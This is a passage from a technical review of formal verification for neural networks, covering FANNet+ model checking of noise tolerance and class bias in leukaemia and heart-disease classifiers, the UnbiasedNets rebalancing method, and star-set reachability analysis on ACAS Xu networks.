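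Naseer and colleagues conjecture that two states that follow the same state can merge if and only if their labels agree. In the case they describe, each of the two states leads only to itself. Merging them when their labels agree is then safe, because the model allows the same sequences of labels before and after the merge.

The noise bound has to go somewhere, and it moves into the formula:

G Φ1 ∨ F ¬Φ2,

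where Φ1 means that the class is correct and Φ2 that the noise is within the bound. In words, the output is always correct, or the noise is eventually outside the bounds. A counterexample is a path on which the noise stays within the bound and the network gives a wrong class.

Such a path needs only two states, the initial one and an output. Naseer therefore gives a completeness threshold of 2, so a bounded search to that depth settles the matter. On so short a path, the temporal operators have almost nothing to do. Written out, the search is for an answer to one question:

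is there a noise vector η within the bound for which F(x + η) is not the correct class?

For a correctly classified seed, this is the negation of the ordinary robustness query R(x, r). Reluplex and other direct solvers can check the same property.

A model with only three states can still be hard to check, because the solver has to work out which ReLUs can switch on or off within the noise bound. It does this by solving the formula instead of enumerating states. On the heart-disease classifier, FANNet+ took between about 3 and 15 seconds, depending on the bound, although the model had the same three states each time.

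FANNet+ is still much faster than FANNet. Naseer and colleagues report a speed-up of up to 8,000 times, based on the leukaemia network, where the average time fell from about 2.4 hours to less than a second. On the heart-disease classifier at 10% noise, it fell from more than 24 hours to 15 seconds, a factor of nearly 6,000. FANNet+ also collected more counterexamples in five minutes, between 100 and 2,181 at various bounds, compared with between 15 and 117 for FANNet.

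All these factors use FANNet as the baseline, so they measure the extra computation needed to list every noise combination. They do not show how FANNet+ compares with a specialised verifier. Naseer and colleagues did not aim to compare running times with such tools because they considered model checking still a fairly new direction for neural networks.

### What the model checker adds to a solver call

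For one seed and one noise bound, a direct call to a complete solver can give any verdict that a model checker can. The model checker may well be slower, since nuXmv relies on a general-purpose solver without Reluplex's special treatment of ReLUs. For a feed-forward network, its benefit is mostly convenience, because the user describes the network, the noise and the requirement in one language, and the tool runs the search and returns any counterexample.

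The stronger reason to use a model checker is that an analyst can extend the model. If the network's output affects its next input, as in a controller, paths become long, and temporal operators such as G and F can express requirements that a single query cannot. The analyst can also use a probabilistic model checker instead, as Naseer later did, to calculate the probability of correct classification under noise.

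Temporal operators can also describe the inside of a feed-forward network if each layer is treated as a moment in time. Sbai reviews one such logic, ReLU temporal logic, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020. Its "next" operator moves one layer deeper, so a formula can relate the input to values two layers later. Their checking procedure covers only part of the logic, and Sbai warns that its high complexity may limit its use on very large networks.

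### Checking a whole region

The method described so far depends on seeds, but output safety concerns a whole region of inputs. The original FANNet could not check the ACAS Xu properties within 24 hours. Naseer and colleagues argue that symbolic inputs do not solve the problem either, because a formula that covers the whole region may be too large for the model checker. FANNet+ therefore checks selected parts of the region, in one of two ways.

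Coarse-grain checking samples inputs at regular intervals. On the ACAS Xu networks it took only a few seconds for each property and network and found no violations, although Reluplex found that property 2 fails on 40 of the 45 networks. The step sizes help to explain why it found none. Property 4 covers distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet and intruder speeds from 700 to 800 feet per second. The steps were 1,000 feet and 400 feet per second, so each of these inputs took a single value. For property 3, the published step is one billionth for every input, which would mean 300 billion values for the distance alone. No checker could visit so many points in a few seconds, so either the published figure is wrong or the procedure differed from its description.

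Random input segmentation covers more of the input space. It divides the range of each input into a few segments, then lets one input take any value in its range and fixes each of the others at a random value from one of its segments. The model checker searches this smaller problem exhaustively. The procedure repeats the search for every combination of segments and for each choice of the input that varies. For property 2, Naseer and colleagues used three segments for the distance, four for each angle and two for each speed, which gave 352 smaller problems per network. These problems are independent, so many processors could share them.

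Each smaller problem covers a line through the region. In the small network, the small triangle of class B is in one corner of the square with δ = 0.7 around (10, 6). With two segments for each input, the procedure checks four lines, two with x1 fixed and two with x2 fixed. A line with x2 fixed in the upper half hits the triangle with probability 1/14, and a line with x1 fixed in the lower half hits it with probability 1/7. The other two lines always miss. The procedure would find the fault in about 20% of runs, whereas testing four random points would find it in about 0.5%.

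In the other 80% of runs, no line contains an error, even though the fault is still there. Neither procedure can prove safety, because the points or lines they check leave almost all of the region unexamined. Naseer and colleagues acknowledge this. FANNet+ never returns UNSAT for these properties, and when it finishes without finding a violation, they record "no counterexample found". They call the method sound, because it examines only inputs in the region and so should raise no false alarms, but incomplete. By their own distinction between verification and falsification, though, both procedures are falsification, because they search for evidence against a property.

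### FANNet+ on the ACAS Xu networks

Naseer and colleagues ran random input segmentation on the first four ACAS Xu properties and compared the results with those of Reluplex and its successor Marabou. Each tool had two hours for each property on each of the 45 networks. Counting the individual results that they list gives these totals:

| Property | Reluplex | Marabou | FANNet+ |
|---|---|---|---|
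| 1 | 21 proved, 24 timeouts | 28 proved, 17 timeouts | 45 timeouts |
| 2 | 2 proved, 40 violated, 3 timeouts | 1 proved, 34 violated, 10 timeouts | 34 violated, 11 timeouts |
| 3 | 42 proved, 3 violated | 42 proved, 3 violated | 3 violated, 2 with no counterexample found, 40 timeouts |
| 4 | 42 proved, 3 violated | 42 proved, 3 violated | 4 reported as violated, 31 with no counterexample found, 10 timeouts |

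FANNet+ does best on property 2, where violations are common. It found as many violations as Marabou, including three on networks where Marabou ran out of time. Reluplex found six that FANNet+ missed. Those misses contradict the claim in the paper's appendix that FANNet+ finds a counterexample within the time limit whenever either of the other tools does. The main text makes an exception for timeouts.

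FANNet+ is of little use when a property holds. Reluplex and Marabou each reached a verdict in 153 of the 180 cases. FANNet+ reported a violation in 41, timed out in 106 and ended without an answer in 33. In all 33, the other two tools proved the property.

These runs are also the basis for the claim that FANNet+ can handle networks with about 80 times as many parameters as before. But FANNet+ did not prove any property of the ACAS Xu networks, which have 13,305 parameters each. The largest network in these experiments for which it proved a property is the heart-disease classifier, which has 622 parameters.

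The tools gave contradictory results in one case. Reluplex and Marabou both proved property 4 on network 2_2, but FANNet+ reported a violation. Naseer and colleagues say they confirmed the counterexample with Marabou's Python interface, and they conclude that FANNet+ is right. If they are right, two well-known verifiers both made a soundness error on a standard benchmark.

The published counterexample is the input [1600, 3, 0, 1100, 720]. Its second value is the angle to the intruder in radians, and property 4 applies only when this angle is between −0.06 and 0.06. An angle of 3 puts the intruder almost directly behind the aircraft. Both are flying in the same direction, the intruder at 720 feet per second and the aircraft at 1,100, so the intruder is falling further behind and "clear of conflict" is sensible advice. Running the network on this input can confirm which advisory it gives, but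 not that the property applies. Unless the published input contains a misprint, it does not violate property 4, and the proofs by Reluplex and Marabou stand. In that case, FANNet+ raised a false alarm of the kind that the FANNet+ paper rules out.

### Was FANNet the first?

In 2019, Naseer and colleagues called FANNet the first methodology based on model checking to investigate noise tolerance, training bias and input-node sensitivity. In 2023, they wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, it had been the first attempt to analyse a neural network by model checking, but earlier work rules out this broader claim.

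The clearest precedent for FANNet is *Incremental Bounded Model Checking of Artificial Neural Networks in CUDA* (Sena, Bessa and colleagues, July 2019), which used a bounded model checker to test the robustness of networks written as programs for graphics processors. The checker, ESBMC-GPU, starts from a known image and checks every image within a chosen Euclidean distance of it. An "assume" statement in the program sets this limit, and an "assert" statement requires the class to stay the same. The checker unrolls the program's loops a little further at each attempt, until it either finds a violation or has unrolled them completely. It produced 28 adversarial cases from images of letters measuring 5 by 5 pixels.

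Sena and colleagues check the program that computes the network, so the same run can also look for faults such as memory errors and division by zero, which FANNet does not do. But the guarantee depends on simplified models of two software libraries, which they tested against the originals. A follow-up, *Incremental Verification of Fixed-Point Implementations of Neural Networks* (2020), extends the approach to the rounded arithmetic of small devices. It first computes ranges for the program's variables and gives them to the checker as known facts, which made some checks about ten times faster.

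Hardware verification tools have been applied for even longer to binarised networks, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1. *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring* (2017) turns such a network into a logic circuit and the circuit into a SAT problem, and reports that this works for networks with thousands of inputs and nodes. By 2019, according to Sbai, researchers had also encoded a binarised network, together with a region of inputs, as a binary decision diagram.

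*BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) later built such diagrams directly from the network's structure. Each output of a block of layers is +1 exactly when at least k of its n inputs have the sign that favours it, and such a condition has a compact diagram. Joining the diagrams of successive blocks gives one for the whole network. This diagram can be used to count the failing inputs in a region, whereas FANNet has to collect them one at a time.

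The work on circuits and decision diagrams is weaker evidence against the broad claim than the work of Sena and colleagues, because it uses model-checking techniques but doesn't model networks as transition systems or check temporal formulas against them. But FANNet+ also makes little use of transition systems or temporal formulas, since its formula reduces to one query about inputs and outputs. The narrower 2019 claim is compatible with all of this earlier work, because none of it uses a model checker to study noise tolerance, input-node sensitivity and class bias together.

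## What have the analyses of noise tolerance, sensitivity and class bias shown?

Most of the evidence on these three properties comes from two small networks that use patients' data, one to distinguish between two types of leukaemia and the other to predict heart disease. The noise-tolerance results are proofs, while the results on sensitivity and class bias rest mainly on incomplete lists of failures.

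### Two medical classifiers

The leukaemia data contain 7,129 genetic measurements for each of 72 patients, who have either acute lymphoblastic leukaemia (ALL) or acute myeloid leukaemia (AML). Naseer and colleagues first reduced the measurements to five genes, using a method that favours genes that predict the type of leukaemia well and do not duplicate one another. They then trained a network with one hidden layer of 20 ReLUs on 38 of the patients and tested it on the other 34. The network classifies all 38 training patients and 32 of the test patients correctly, and those 32 serve as seeds. Noise affects all five genes.

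In 2023, Naseer and colleagues added the 622-parameter heart-disease classifier, which has three hidden layers and predicts from 13 attributes whether a patient's blood vessels are narrowing. They trained it on 261 patients, and it correctly classifies 36 of the 42 test patients. They applied noise only to the four continuous attributes, because measurement noise is much less likely to change the nine discrete ones.

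### How much noise the classifiers tolerate

No noise of up to 11% changes the class of any leukaemia seed, so that network's noise tolerance is 11%. The heart-disease classifier already fails at 1% for at least one seed, which puts its tolerance below 1%. For larger bounds, Naseer and colleagues list a verdict for each seed, and counting the verdicts gives these totals:

| Classifier | Noise bound | Seeds that can fail |
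|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia | 11% | 0 of 32 |
| Leukaemia | 20% | 3 of 32 |
| Leukaemia | 30% | 5 of 32 |
| Leukaemia | 40% | 8 of 32 |
| Heart disease | 2% | 5 of 36 |
| Heart disease | 5% | 8 of 36 |
| Heart disease | 8% | 10 of 36 |
| Heart disease | 10% | 13 of 36 |

Each verdict rests on either a counterexample or a proof.

The weakest seed can tolerate much less noise than the rest. Of the 36 heart-disease seeds, 23 withstand 10% noise, more than ten times the tolerance of the network as a whole. The seeds exclude patients whom the network misclassifies without noise. When those patients are included, the network's answer is correct and withstands 10% noise for 23 of 42 test patients, or 55%, although its test accuracy is 86%. Whether the leukaemia network's 11% tolerance is enough depends on how accurately laboratories can measure the five genes, which Naseer and colleagues do not report.

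The proofs cover only the listed seeds and the noise in the model. In 2019, Naseer and colleagues stated the 11% tolerance on the assumption that noise comes in whole percentages. That gives 23 possible values for each gene and about 6.4 million noise vectors for each patient, but a failure could lie between these values. For example, take a network with one input x and two hidden units:

h1 = ReLU(x − 100.5)

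h2 = ReLU(100.5 − x)

The network assigns class A if h1 + h2 exceeds 0.25 and class B otherwise. It assigns the seed x = 100 to class A, because h2 is 0.5. Any whole percentage of noise moves x to another whole number, where h1 + h2 is still at least 0.5, so a model checker limited to whole percentages would prove a tolerance of 11% or more. But noise of 0.5% moves x to 100.5, where h1 and h2 are both zero and the network assigns class B.

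FANNet+ represents noise by a symbol and also gives a tolerance of 11%. Naseer and colleagues do not state whether the symbol stands for whole percentages or any real number, so it is safest to assume that the proof covers only whole percentages. Repeating the 32 checks with real-valued noise, which nuXmv supports, would show whether the tolerance also holds for fractional percentages. A whole percentage that causes a failure would still do so if fractions were allowed, so allowing them could raise the numbers of failing seeds in the table but not lower them.

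### Class bias in the lists of failures

Naseer and colleagues looked for bias between diagnoses, rather than between groups of people, by using FANNet+ to collect counterexamples until a five-minute timeout and then comparing the two classes. In the leukaemia network, nearly all the failures were AML patients misclassified as ALL, even under large noise. About 70% of the training patients had ALL. The heart-disease network failed in both directions, but it more often misclassified healthy patients as having narrowed vessels. Its training data were more balanced, with 55% of patients having narrowed vessels. Naseer and colleagues call the first bias strong and the second moderate, and they consider the make-up of the training data the likely cause of both.

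Each counterexample is a real failure, but the proportions in a list of counterexamples are much less reliable, because the list is not a random sample of all failures. A solver returns counterexamples in an order that depends on how it searches, and the timeout cuts the list short.

In the small two-input network, the order in which a solver returns counterexamples can matter a lot. At the first seed, (10, 6), with a 20% bound, 265 whole-percentage noise vectors cause misclassification, of which 254 lower x1, 4 leave it unchanged and 7 raise it. A solver that started from the lowest values of x1 could return 258 counterexamples before the first one with positive noise on x1, while one that started from the highest values would return the seven positive ones first. An analyst who stopped after those seven would wrongly conclude that only positive noise on x1 is harmful. A random sample of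 100 of the 265 vectors would include at least one of the seven about 97% of the time.

Comparing classes by their counterexample counts can also mislead. A solver finds more counterexamples in five minutes at seeds where each search is quick, so a class can dominate the list because its seeds are easier to search. FANNet's shortcut of reusing one seed's noise vectors at the other seeds can also distort the counts.

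For leukaemia, the direction of the bias is still believable because the imbalance in the list is extreme. The test set has 14 AML patients and 20 ALL patients, so a surplus of AML patients does not explain the imbalance. But the list is not a sound basis for estimating the size of the bias.

Both analyses could have produced stronger evidence about class bias. For the leukaemia network, the published table shows which seeds can fail at each noise bound, but not the class of each seed. If all eight seeds that fail at 40% were AML, the table would prove a bias towards ALL at that bound, for those patients and that noise model. For the heart-disease network, testing every whole-percentage noise vector within 10% at all 36 seeds would take about 7 million runs, or less than a minute on an ordinary computer, and would give the exact number of failures in each class.

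### Is input i5 insensitive to positive noise?

The fifth gene, input i5, shows how an incomplete list of counterexamples can mislead. In 2019, Naseer and colleagues found no counterexample with positive noise on i5. They suggested that knowing the sensitive inputs could help engineers decide which ones to measure with the most expensive equipment. The longer list from FANNet+, at a 40% bound, contained a few failures with positive noise on i5. Naseer and colleagues then described the input as only "relatively insensitive" to positive noise.

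The new counterexamples refute the claim that failures never involve positive noise on i5. They do not show that this noise contributes to any failure, because noise on the other four genes might have been enough, just as noise on x2 was enough in the small network's seven counterexamples with positive noise on x1. A direct query has to compare two runs of the network:

for a seed x, is there noise η on the other four genes, and positive noise p on i5, all within 40%, such that the network is correct with η alone but wrong with η and p together?

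If the verdict is SAT for any seed, positive noise on i5 can cause an error. If it is UNSAT for all 32 seeds, positive noise on i5 never turns a correct answer into a wrong one within the noise model. Every failure in the FANNet+ list that includes such noise would then also occur without it. Checking whether positive noise on i5 alone can cause an error is simpler. If noise comes in whole percentages, this takes 1,280 runs of the network (40 values for each of 32 seeds) and no solver.

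Naseer's 2023 poster with Shafique, which the 2024 thesis reproduces, provides better evidence on i5. The poster studies node robustness bias, meaning that noise on a single input harms one class more than another. The experiment used ten networks trained on the leukaemia data. For each input in turn, the probabilistic model checker Storm calculated the probability of a correct classification as the noise on that input increased to 20%. Storm calculates over the range of noise instead of collecting failures until a timeout, so search order does not affect the result.

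For AML patients, i5 was the most sensitive of the five inputs to negative noise but very insensitive to positive noise. For ALL patients, i5 showed no such contrast. This result supports the pattern in the FANNet lists and suggests that the pattern is not peculiar to one trained network. However, the analysis adds noise to only one gene at a time, so it does not answer the two-run query.

Naseer considered whether the spread of the measurements explains the pattern, but a large variance is not enough to explain it. Among AML patients in the training data, i5 has about eight times the variance of the next most variable gene. Among ALL patients, the third gene varies most by an even wider margin, yet the networks show no similar contrast between positive and negative noise on it.

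### Does an imbalanced training set cause the bias?

Of the leukaemia and heart-disease networks, the one trained on the more imbalanced dataset showed the stronger bias. But the two cases also differ in the disease, the inputs and the depth of the network, so comparing them gives only weak evidence about what caused the bias.

The poster includes a more direct test. The leukaemia data are long-tailed, with 27 patients with ALL and 11 with AML in the training set. Naseer and Shafique trained ten networks on the full set and ten more on balanced sets. They made a new balanced set for each network by randomly removing patients with ALL until both classes were the same size.

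With the full training set, noise reduced the probability of correctly classifying AML patients but not ALL patients. When the training set had equal numbers of each, this bias largely disappeared at low noise. At higher noise it reversed. Accuracy fell for ALL patients, while the probability of correctly classifying AML patients was close to 1.

Changing the class sizes changed which class was more vulnerable, which suggests that the imbalance contributes to the bias. But the deletions also reduced the training set from 38 patients to 22. A fairer comparison would include networks trained on 22 patients in the original proportions, about 16 with ALL and 6 with AML.

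In *UnbiasedNets*, Naseer, Prabakaran and colleagues (2023) also deleted ALL patients at random to equalise the classes, but their networks still misclassified AML patients more often, the opposite of the poster's result. Both experiments used five selected genes and networks with a single hidden layer. The poster measured bias using probabilities for noise of up to 20%, while *UnbiasedNets* used misclassifications found under noise of up to 40%. With so few patients, the result may also depend on which ones were kept after the random deletion. Both experiments show that equal class sizes do not guarantee equal robustness, but together they do not establish which class is then less robust.

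### UnbiasedNets

Naseer, Prabakaran and colleagues conclude that a balanced dataset should not be defined by equal numbers. In their definition, each class must have about the same density, meaning the same average number of examples per unit volume of the input space that the class occupies. They designed UnbiasedNets to change the training data accordingly:

1. It searches for counterexamples around the test samples and records how often each class fails.
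2. For each class, it finds the range of every input in the training data and widens it by the network's noise tolerance. It then narrows the ranges again where classes overlap, and around the centres of the most compact inputs.
3. It draws random synthetic examples from these ranges, with more for the classes that fail more often.
4. It groups similar examples by K-means clustering, which assigns each example to the nearest of several centres, and keeps one example per group.
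5. It checks whether the inputs in the new data are correlated in roughly the same way as in the original data. If they are not, it generates new examples.

To measure bias, Naseer, Prabakaran and colleagues calculate for each class i the ratio Rᵢ of misclassified to correctly classified inputs. The bias score is the largest gap between one class's ratio and the average ratio of the others:

B = max over i of |Rᵢ − average of Rⱼ over all other classes j|

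If a network misclassifies 2 inputs of one class and classifies 8 correctly, that class's ratio of errors to correct answers is 0.25. If the only other class has no errors, B is also 0.25. B is zero when all classes have the same ratio. It has no upper limit; for example, 8 errors and 2 correct answers would give a ratio of 4.

They tested the method on the leukaemia data and on Iris, a dataset with equal numbers of three kinds of iris flower. They compared it with four standard ways of balancing class sizes. Random undersampling deletes examples from the larger class, and random oversampling duplicates examples from the smaller one. SMOTE creates new examples between existing ones, and ADASYN is a related method. They repeated each method ten times, and the table gives the average bias score and its standard deviation.

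| Training data | Leukaemia | Iris |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.223 | 0.473 |
| Random undersampling | 0.171 ± 0.07 | 0.504 ± 0.11 |
| Random oversampling | 0.221 ± 0.07 | 0.806 ± 0.36 |
| SMOTE | 0.145 ± 0.08 | 0.771 ± 0.72 |
| ADASYN | 0.243 ± 0.06 | Not suitable |
| UnbiasedNets | 0.124 ± 0.05 | 0.491 ± 0.15 |

On leukaemia, UnbiasedNets has the lowest average score, a little over half the original. Its lead over SMOTE is 0.02, less than the standard deviation of either method. The score for the original data has no standard deviation, so it is unclear how much retraining alone would change it. The test is also not independent of training, because failures around the test samples determine how many synthetic examples each class receives.

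On Iris, UnbiasedNets beats the other methods but does slightly worse than leaving the data unchanged. The comparison also disadvantages oversampling and SMOTE. These two methods need classes of unequal size, so Naseer, Prabakaran and colleagues first discarded half of the flowers to create an imbalance. The researchers acknowledge that this loss of data may partly explain the poor scores.

A further experiment on the leukaemia data tested the two main parts of UnbiasedNets separately. Adding synthetic AML examples reduced the bias slightly more than the full method did, and deleting similar ALL examples reduced it most. Naseer, Prabakaran and colleagues still recommend combining the two, because deletion leaves less data to learn from and synthetic examples may add little variety. Those are reasonable concerns about accuracy on new patients, but the experiment gives no evidence that the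 combination reduces bias more than either part alone.

All three Iris classes have the same number of training examples, yet the original network has a score of 0.473, so unequal class sizes are not necessary for bias. Unequal density could still explain the bias, but Naseer, Prabakaran and colleagues do not measure density in either dataset.

They also trained a network on MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits in which the ten classes are nearly equal in size. Its test accuracy was 98.78%, but its bias score was 0.84. They infer from the three datasets that bias grows with the number of classes, perhaps because more classes resemble one another. But the scores are hard to compare, because the MNIST failures came from a gradient-based attack instead of a model checker, and because a score based on the largest gap tends to rise with the number of classes.

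UnbiasedNets could not reduce the bias on MNIST. Handwritten digits vary so much in position and shape that each pixel has a very wide range of values, and random values from those ranges do not produce realistic digits.

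## How does reachability analysis find every output a network can give?

A list of counterexamples is incomplete whenever the search stops early. Reachability analysis doesn't look for failures one at a time. It starts with the whole set of inputs that an analyst wants to cover and works out what each layer turns that set into. If R₀ is the input set and Lᵢ is the function that layer i computes, then

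Rᵢ = the set of all Lᵢ(x) for x in Rᵢ₋₁.

The last of these sets is the network's reachable set, which contains exactly the outputs the network can give for those inputs. If none of them violates a specification, the specification holds.

The exact reachable set can take too long to compute, so many tools compute an over-approximation, a set that contains the reachable set and possibly more. If the over-approximation contains no forbidden output, neither does the reachable set, and the proof is valid. If it does contain a forbidden output, the network may still be unable to produce it, so the verdict is "unknown".

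### Intervals

The simplest way to represent a set is to give each neuron a range. For example, the small network's first seed is (10, 6). With 10% relative noise, x1 lies between 9 and 11, and x2 lies between 5.4 and 6.6. Then h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) lies between 2.4 and 5.6, and h2 = ReLU(x2 − 4) lies between 1.4 and 2.6. Adding these ranges gives 3.8 to 8.2 for h1 + h2.

Suppose the specification requires h1 + h2 to be at most 7.5. It holds because the sum is still x1 − 4, which here lies between 5 and 7. The intervals cannot prove it because they again combine a low x2 in one unit with a high x2 in the other.

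Splitting the input set, which *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) also illustrates, works here too. Dividing the range of x2 into three equal pieces lowers the upper bound to 7.4. But each additional input that is split multiplies the number of boxes, so dividing each of the five ACAS Xu inputs into three pieces already makes 243.

### Star sets

A better representation keeps track of which inputs each neuron depends on. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2019), in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, used star sets, which had earlier served for the analysis of large linear systems. A star set consists of all points

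c + α1·v1 + … + αm·vm, where Cα ≤ d.

Here c is the centre, v1 to vm are fixed directions, and α1 to αm are variables. The matrix C and the vector d define linear inequalities that the variables must satisfy. Every bounded convex polyhedron can be described this way. The centre and the directions can also be images, as in *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020).

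For the first seed with 10% noise, the centre is (10, 6), the directions are (1, 0) and (0, 0.6), and both variables lie between −1 and 1.

A layer first multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a bias vector b. This affine step turns the star set into another star set with centre Wc + b, directions Wv1 to Wvm, and the same inequalities. The step is exact, because multiplying a sum by W is the same as multiplying each of its terms. In the small network it gives

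x1 − x2 = 4 + α1 − 0.6·α2

x2 − 4 = 2 + 0.6·α2.

Both expressions are positive throughout the set, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged. Their sum is 6 + α1, which ranges exactly from 5 to 7, so it always stays below the limit of 7.5.

Zonotopes can also be used to prove it. A zonotope is a star set whose only inequalities keep each variable between −1 and 1. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) explains that the affine step is exact for zonotopes as well. The input box is already a zonotope, so the two methods can differ only at a ReLU that could be active or inactive.

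### When the sign of a ReLU is undecided

That happens at the first seed when the noise rises to 30%:

x1 − x2 = 4 + 3·α1 − 1.8·α2, which ranges from −0.8 to 8.8

x2 − 4 = 2 + 1.8·α2, which ranges from 0.2 to 3.8.

The second unit is always active, but the first can be active or inactive, so the exact method splits the star set in two. The first part has the extra constraint 4 + 3·α1 − 1.8·α2 ≥ 0, and h1 equals the left-hand side. In the second part, that expression is negative and h1 is zero. The sum h1 + h2 ranges from 3 to 9 in the first part and from 3 to 3.8 in the second, so its exact range is 3 to 9.

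Each undecided ReLU can double the number of star sets, so N ReLUs can produce up to 2^N of them. For an ACAS Xu network, which has 300 ReLUs, the limit is about 10^90. But most combinations of active and inactive ReLUs never occur. Tran and colleagues obtained 421 star sets for one of these networks on the inputs of property 3.

Their approximate method avoids the split. It replaces the output of the undecided ReLU with a new variable β and adds three inequalities:

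β ≥ 0

β ≥ z

β ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l),

where z is the value that enters the ReLU, and l and u are the lowest and highest values of z. On a graph of β against z, the inequalities enclose a triangle that contains the bent line of the ReLU. The result is still a single star set, at the cost of one more variable and three more inequalities for each undecided ReLU.

For the small network at 30% noise, this method puts h1 + h2 between 3 and 9.3. The upper bound is too high because of inputs such as (13, 7.8), where h1 is 5.2 but the triangle allows 5.5.

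A zonotope cannot represent inequalities that link several variables, so it encloses the ReLU in a parallelogram instead of a triangle. Here the parallelogram includes values of h1 as low as −0.73, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number.

| Method | h1 + h2 with 10% noise | h1 + h2 with 30% noise |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 3.8 to 8.2 | 0.2 to 12.6 |
| Zonotope | 5 to 7 | 2.77 to 9.3 |
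| Approximate star set | 5 to 7 | 3 to 9.3 |
| Exact star sets | 5 to 7 | 3 to 9 |

At 30% noise, the approximate star set can prove that the sum never falls below 2.9, but the zonotope cannot. Only the exact method can prove that the sum never exceeds 9.2.

Zonotopes are still attractive because they are fast. A neuron's range in a zonotope can be found by adding up absolute values, whereas in a star set each end of the range requires solving a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints. Debbas and colleagues also use constrained zonotopes, to which they add the inequalities β ≥ 0 and β ≥ z. This restores the triangle, but finding the range then requires linear programs again.

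*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) describes a coarser option, a relaxed star method in which a parameter sets how much extra over-approximation to accept. The relaxed set contains the approximate set, which contains the exact set.

### Several answers from one set

With 10% noise, the reachable set of the small network's hidden layer is a single star set, and it answers most of the questions that an analyst might ask about the first seed. It gives the range of each unit and of their sum, which settles output safety. It also settles robustness. The network assigns class A when h1 − h2 is positive, and

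h1 − h2 = 2 + α1 − 1.2·α2,

which can fall to −0.2. So some noise within 10% leads to class B.

Because α1 and α2 are still the variables of the input box, the same expression also identifies every failing input, namely those where α1 − 1.2·α2 ≤ −2. These inputs form a triangle with corners (9, 6.6), (9, 6.5) and (9.2, 6.6), which covers 1/240 of the box. The triangle contains all four whole-percentage counterexamples at this seed and the fractional percentages between them.

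Tran and colleagues did the same for an ACAS Xu network, using a modified version of property 3 that the network violates. Of the 421 star sets in the reachable set, 60 contained forbidden outputs. Once the reachable set was available, tracing these 60 back to the inputs took about one second and gave the complete set of counterexamples.

A complete set of failures would be a much better basis for studying class bias than FANNet's lists, because search order can't distort it. The leukaemia network has only 20 ReLUs, so the analysis would produce at most about a million star sets per patient, and probably far fewer. An analyst could use these to calculate what share of the noise region causes an error for each AML and ALL patient.

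The expression for h1 − h2 also shows the network's sensitivity to a single input. Setting α2 to zero removes the noise on x2 and leaves 2 + α1, which is never below 1. Setting α1 to zero leaves 2 − 1.2·α2, which is never below 0.8. Both stay positive, which confirms that noise on one input alone cannot change the class.

The set can also serve for the definition of sensitivity that compares pairs of noisy inputs. To check x1, the analyst uses the same α2 in both copies of the expression but a separate variable for x1 in each:

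2 + α1 − 1.2·α2 > 0 and 2 + α1′ − 1.2·α2 ≤ 0.

The values α2 = 1, α1 = 0 and α1′ = −1 satisfy both inequalities. They stand for (10, 6.6) and (9, 6.6), the pair that showed earlier that x1 is sensitive. If the exact reachable set consists of many star sets, the analyst must compare every pair of them this way. With an approximate set, the check can prove that an input is insensitive but not that it is sensitive, because a solution might involve outputs the network cannot give.

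Reusing a reachable set to check several properties saves a lot of time. In Tran and colleagues' experiments, computing the set took about 95% of the verification time on average, and checking it against the specification took the rest. ACAS Xu properties 1 and 2 cover the same inputs, for example, so one reachable set per network is enough for both. A solver such as Reluplex has to start again for each property.

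Measuring noise tolerance requires several reachable sets, one for each noise bound the analyst tries. For one image of a handwritten digit and a network with 140 neurons in five hidden layers, Tran and colleagues proved a tolerance of 0.0046 with zonotopes and 0.0048 with approximate star sets. The exact method proved at least 0.0058 before the computer ran out of memory. All three figures are lower bounds for the same network and image, so the differences between them come from the methods.

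### Exact and approximate analysis of ACAS Xu

Tran and colleagues compared six methods on property 3, which forbids "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and approaching fast, using 11 networks that satisfy it. One was an older exact method that works directly with polyhedra, so its affine step takes a lot of computation. Another was DeepPoly, which bounds each ReLU with one lower and one upper line and so uses only two of the triangle's three inequalities.

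| Method | Networks proved, of 11 | Time per network |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 11 | 42 to 715 seconds |
| Polyhedra | 10 | 233 to 2,759 seconds, and one timeout after an hour |
| Exact star sets | 11 | 6 to 44 seconds |
| Approximate star sets | 11 | 5.5 to 7.5 seconds |
| DeepPoly | 5 | 5.3 to 6.4 seconds |
| Zonotopes | 4 | About 0.1 seconds or less |

The third inequality changed the outcome on six networks and added almost no time. But Tran and colleagues ran DeepPoly and the zonotope method in their own reimplementations, so the original tools' times may differ. Much of the exact star method's speed also came from running on 90 processor cores. On a single core, it took 790 seconds for one of these networks, compared with 653 for Reluplex.

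The software from that work has since become a MATLAB tool called NNV. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) describe its latest version, which also handles fairness properties. They tested it on 20 instances each of properties 3 and 4, with a limit of 900 seconds per run. Property 4 likewise forbids "clear of conflict", but for an intruder that is flying away.

| Property | Method | Verified | Violated | Unknown | Timed out | Mean time |
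|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Exact | 8 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 58.23 seconds |
| 3 | Approximate | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0.69 seconds |
| 3 | Relaxed | 1 | 2 | 17 | 0 | 0.30 seconds |
| 4 | Exact | 9 | 3 | 0 | 8 | 83.99 seconds |
| 4 | Approximate | 9 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0.90 seconds |
| 4 | Relaxed | 1 | 2 | 17 | 0 | 0.30 seconds |

The mean times for the exact method evidently exclude timeouts. For property 3, the nine runs that timed out at 900 seconds would alone bring the mean over 20 instances to 405 seconds.

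In theory the exact method settles every instance, but under this time limit it proved only 17, while the approximate method proved 19 and took less than a second on average. The properties probably hold in most of the instances that the approximate method left unknown. Reluplex and Marabou had found that each of the two properties fails on only three of the 45 networks, and NNV3 found three violations of each. That leaves 17 instances of each property that should hold, and the approximate method proved 10 for one property and 9 for the other.

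Tumlin and colleagues also ran a commercial library from MathWorks, which offers only interval bounds for this kind of specification. It proved none of the 40 instances and found four violations. So intervals fail on real networks for the same reason as on the small one, and the errors accumulate over six hidden layers.

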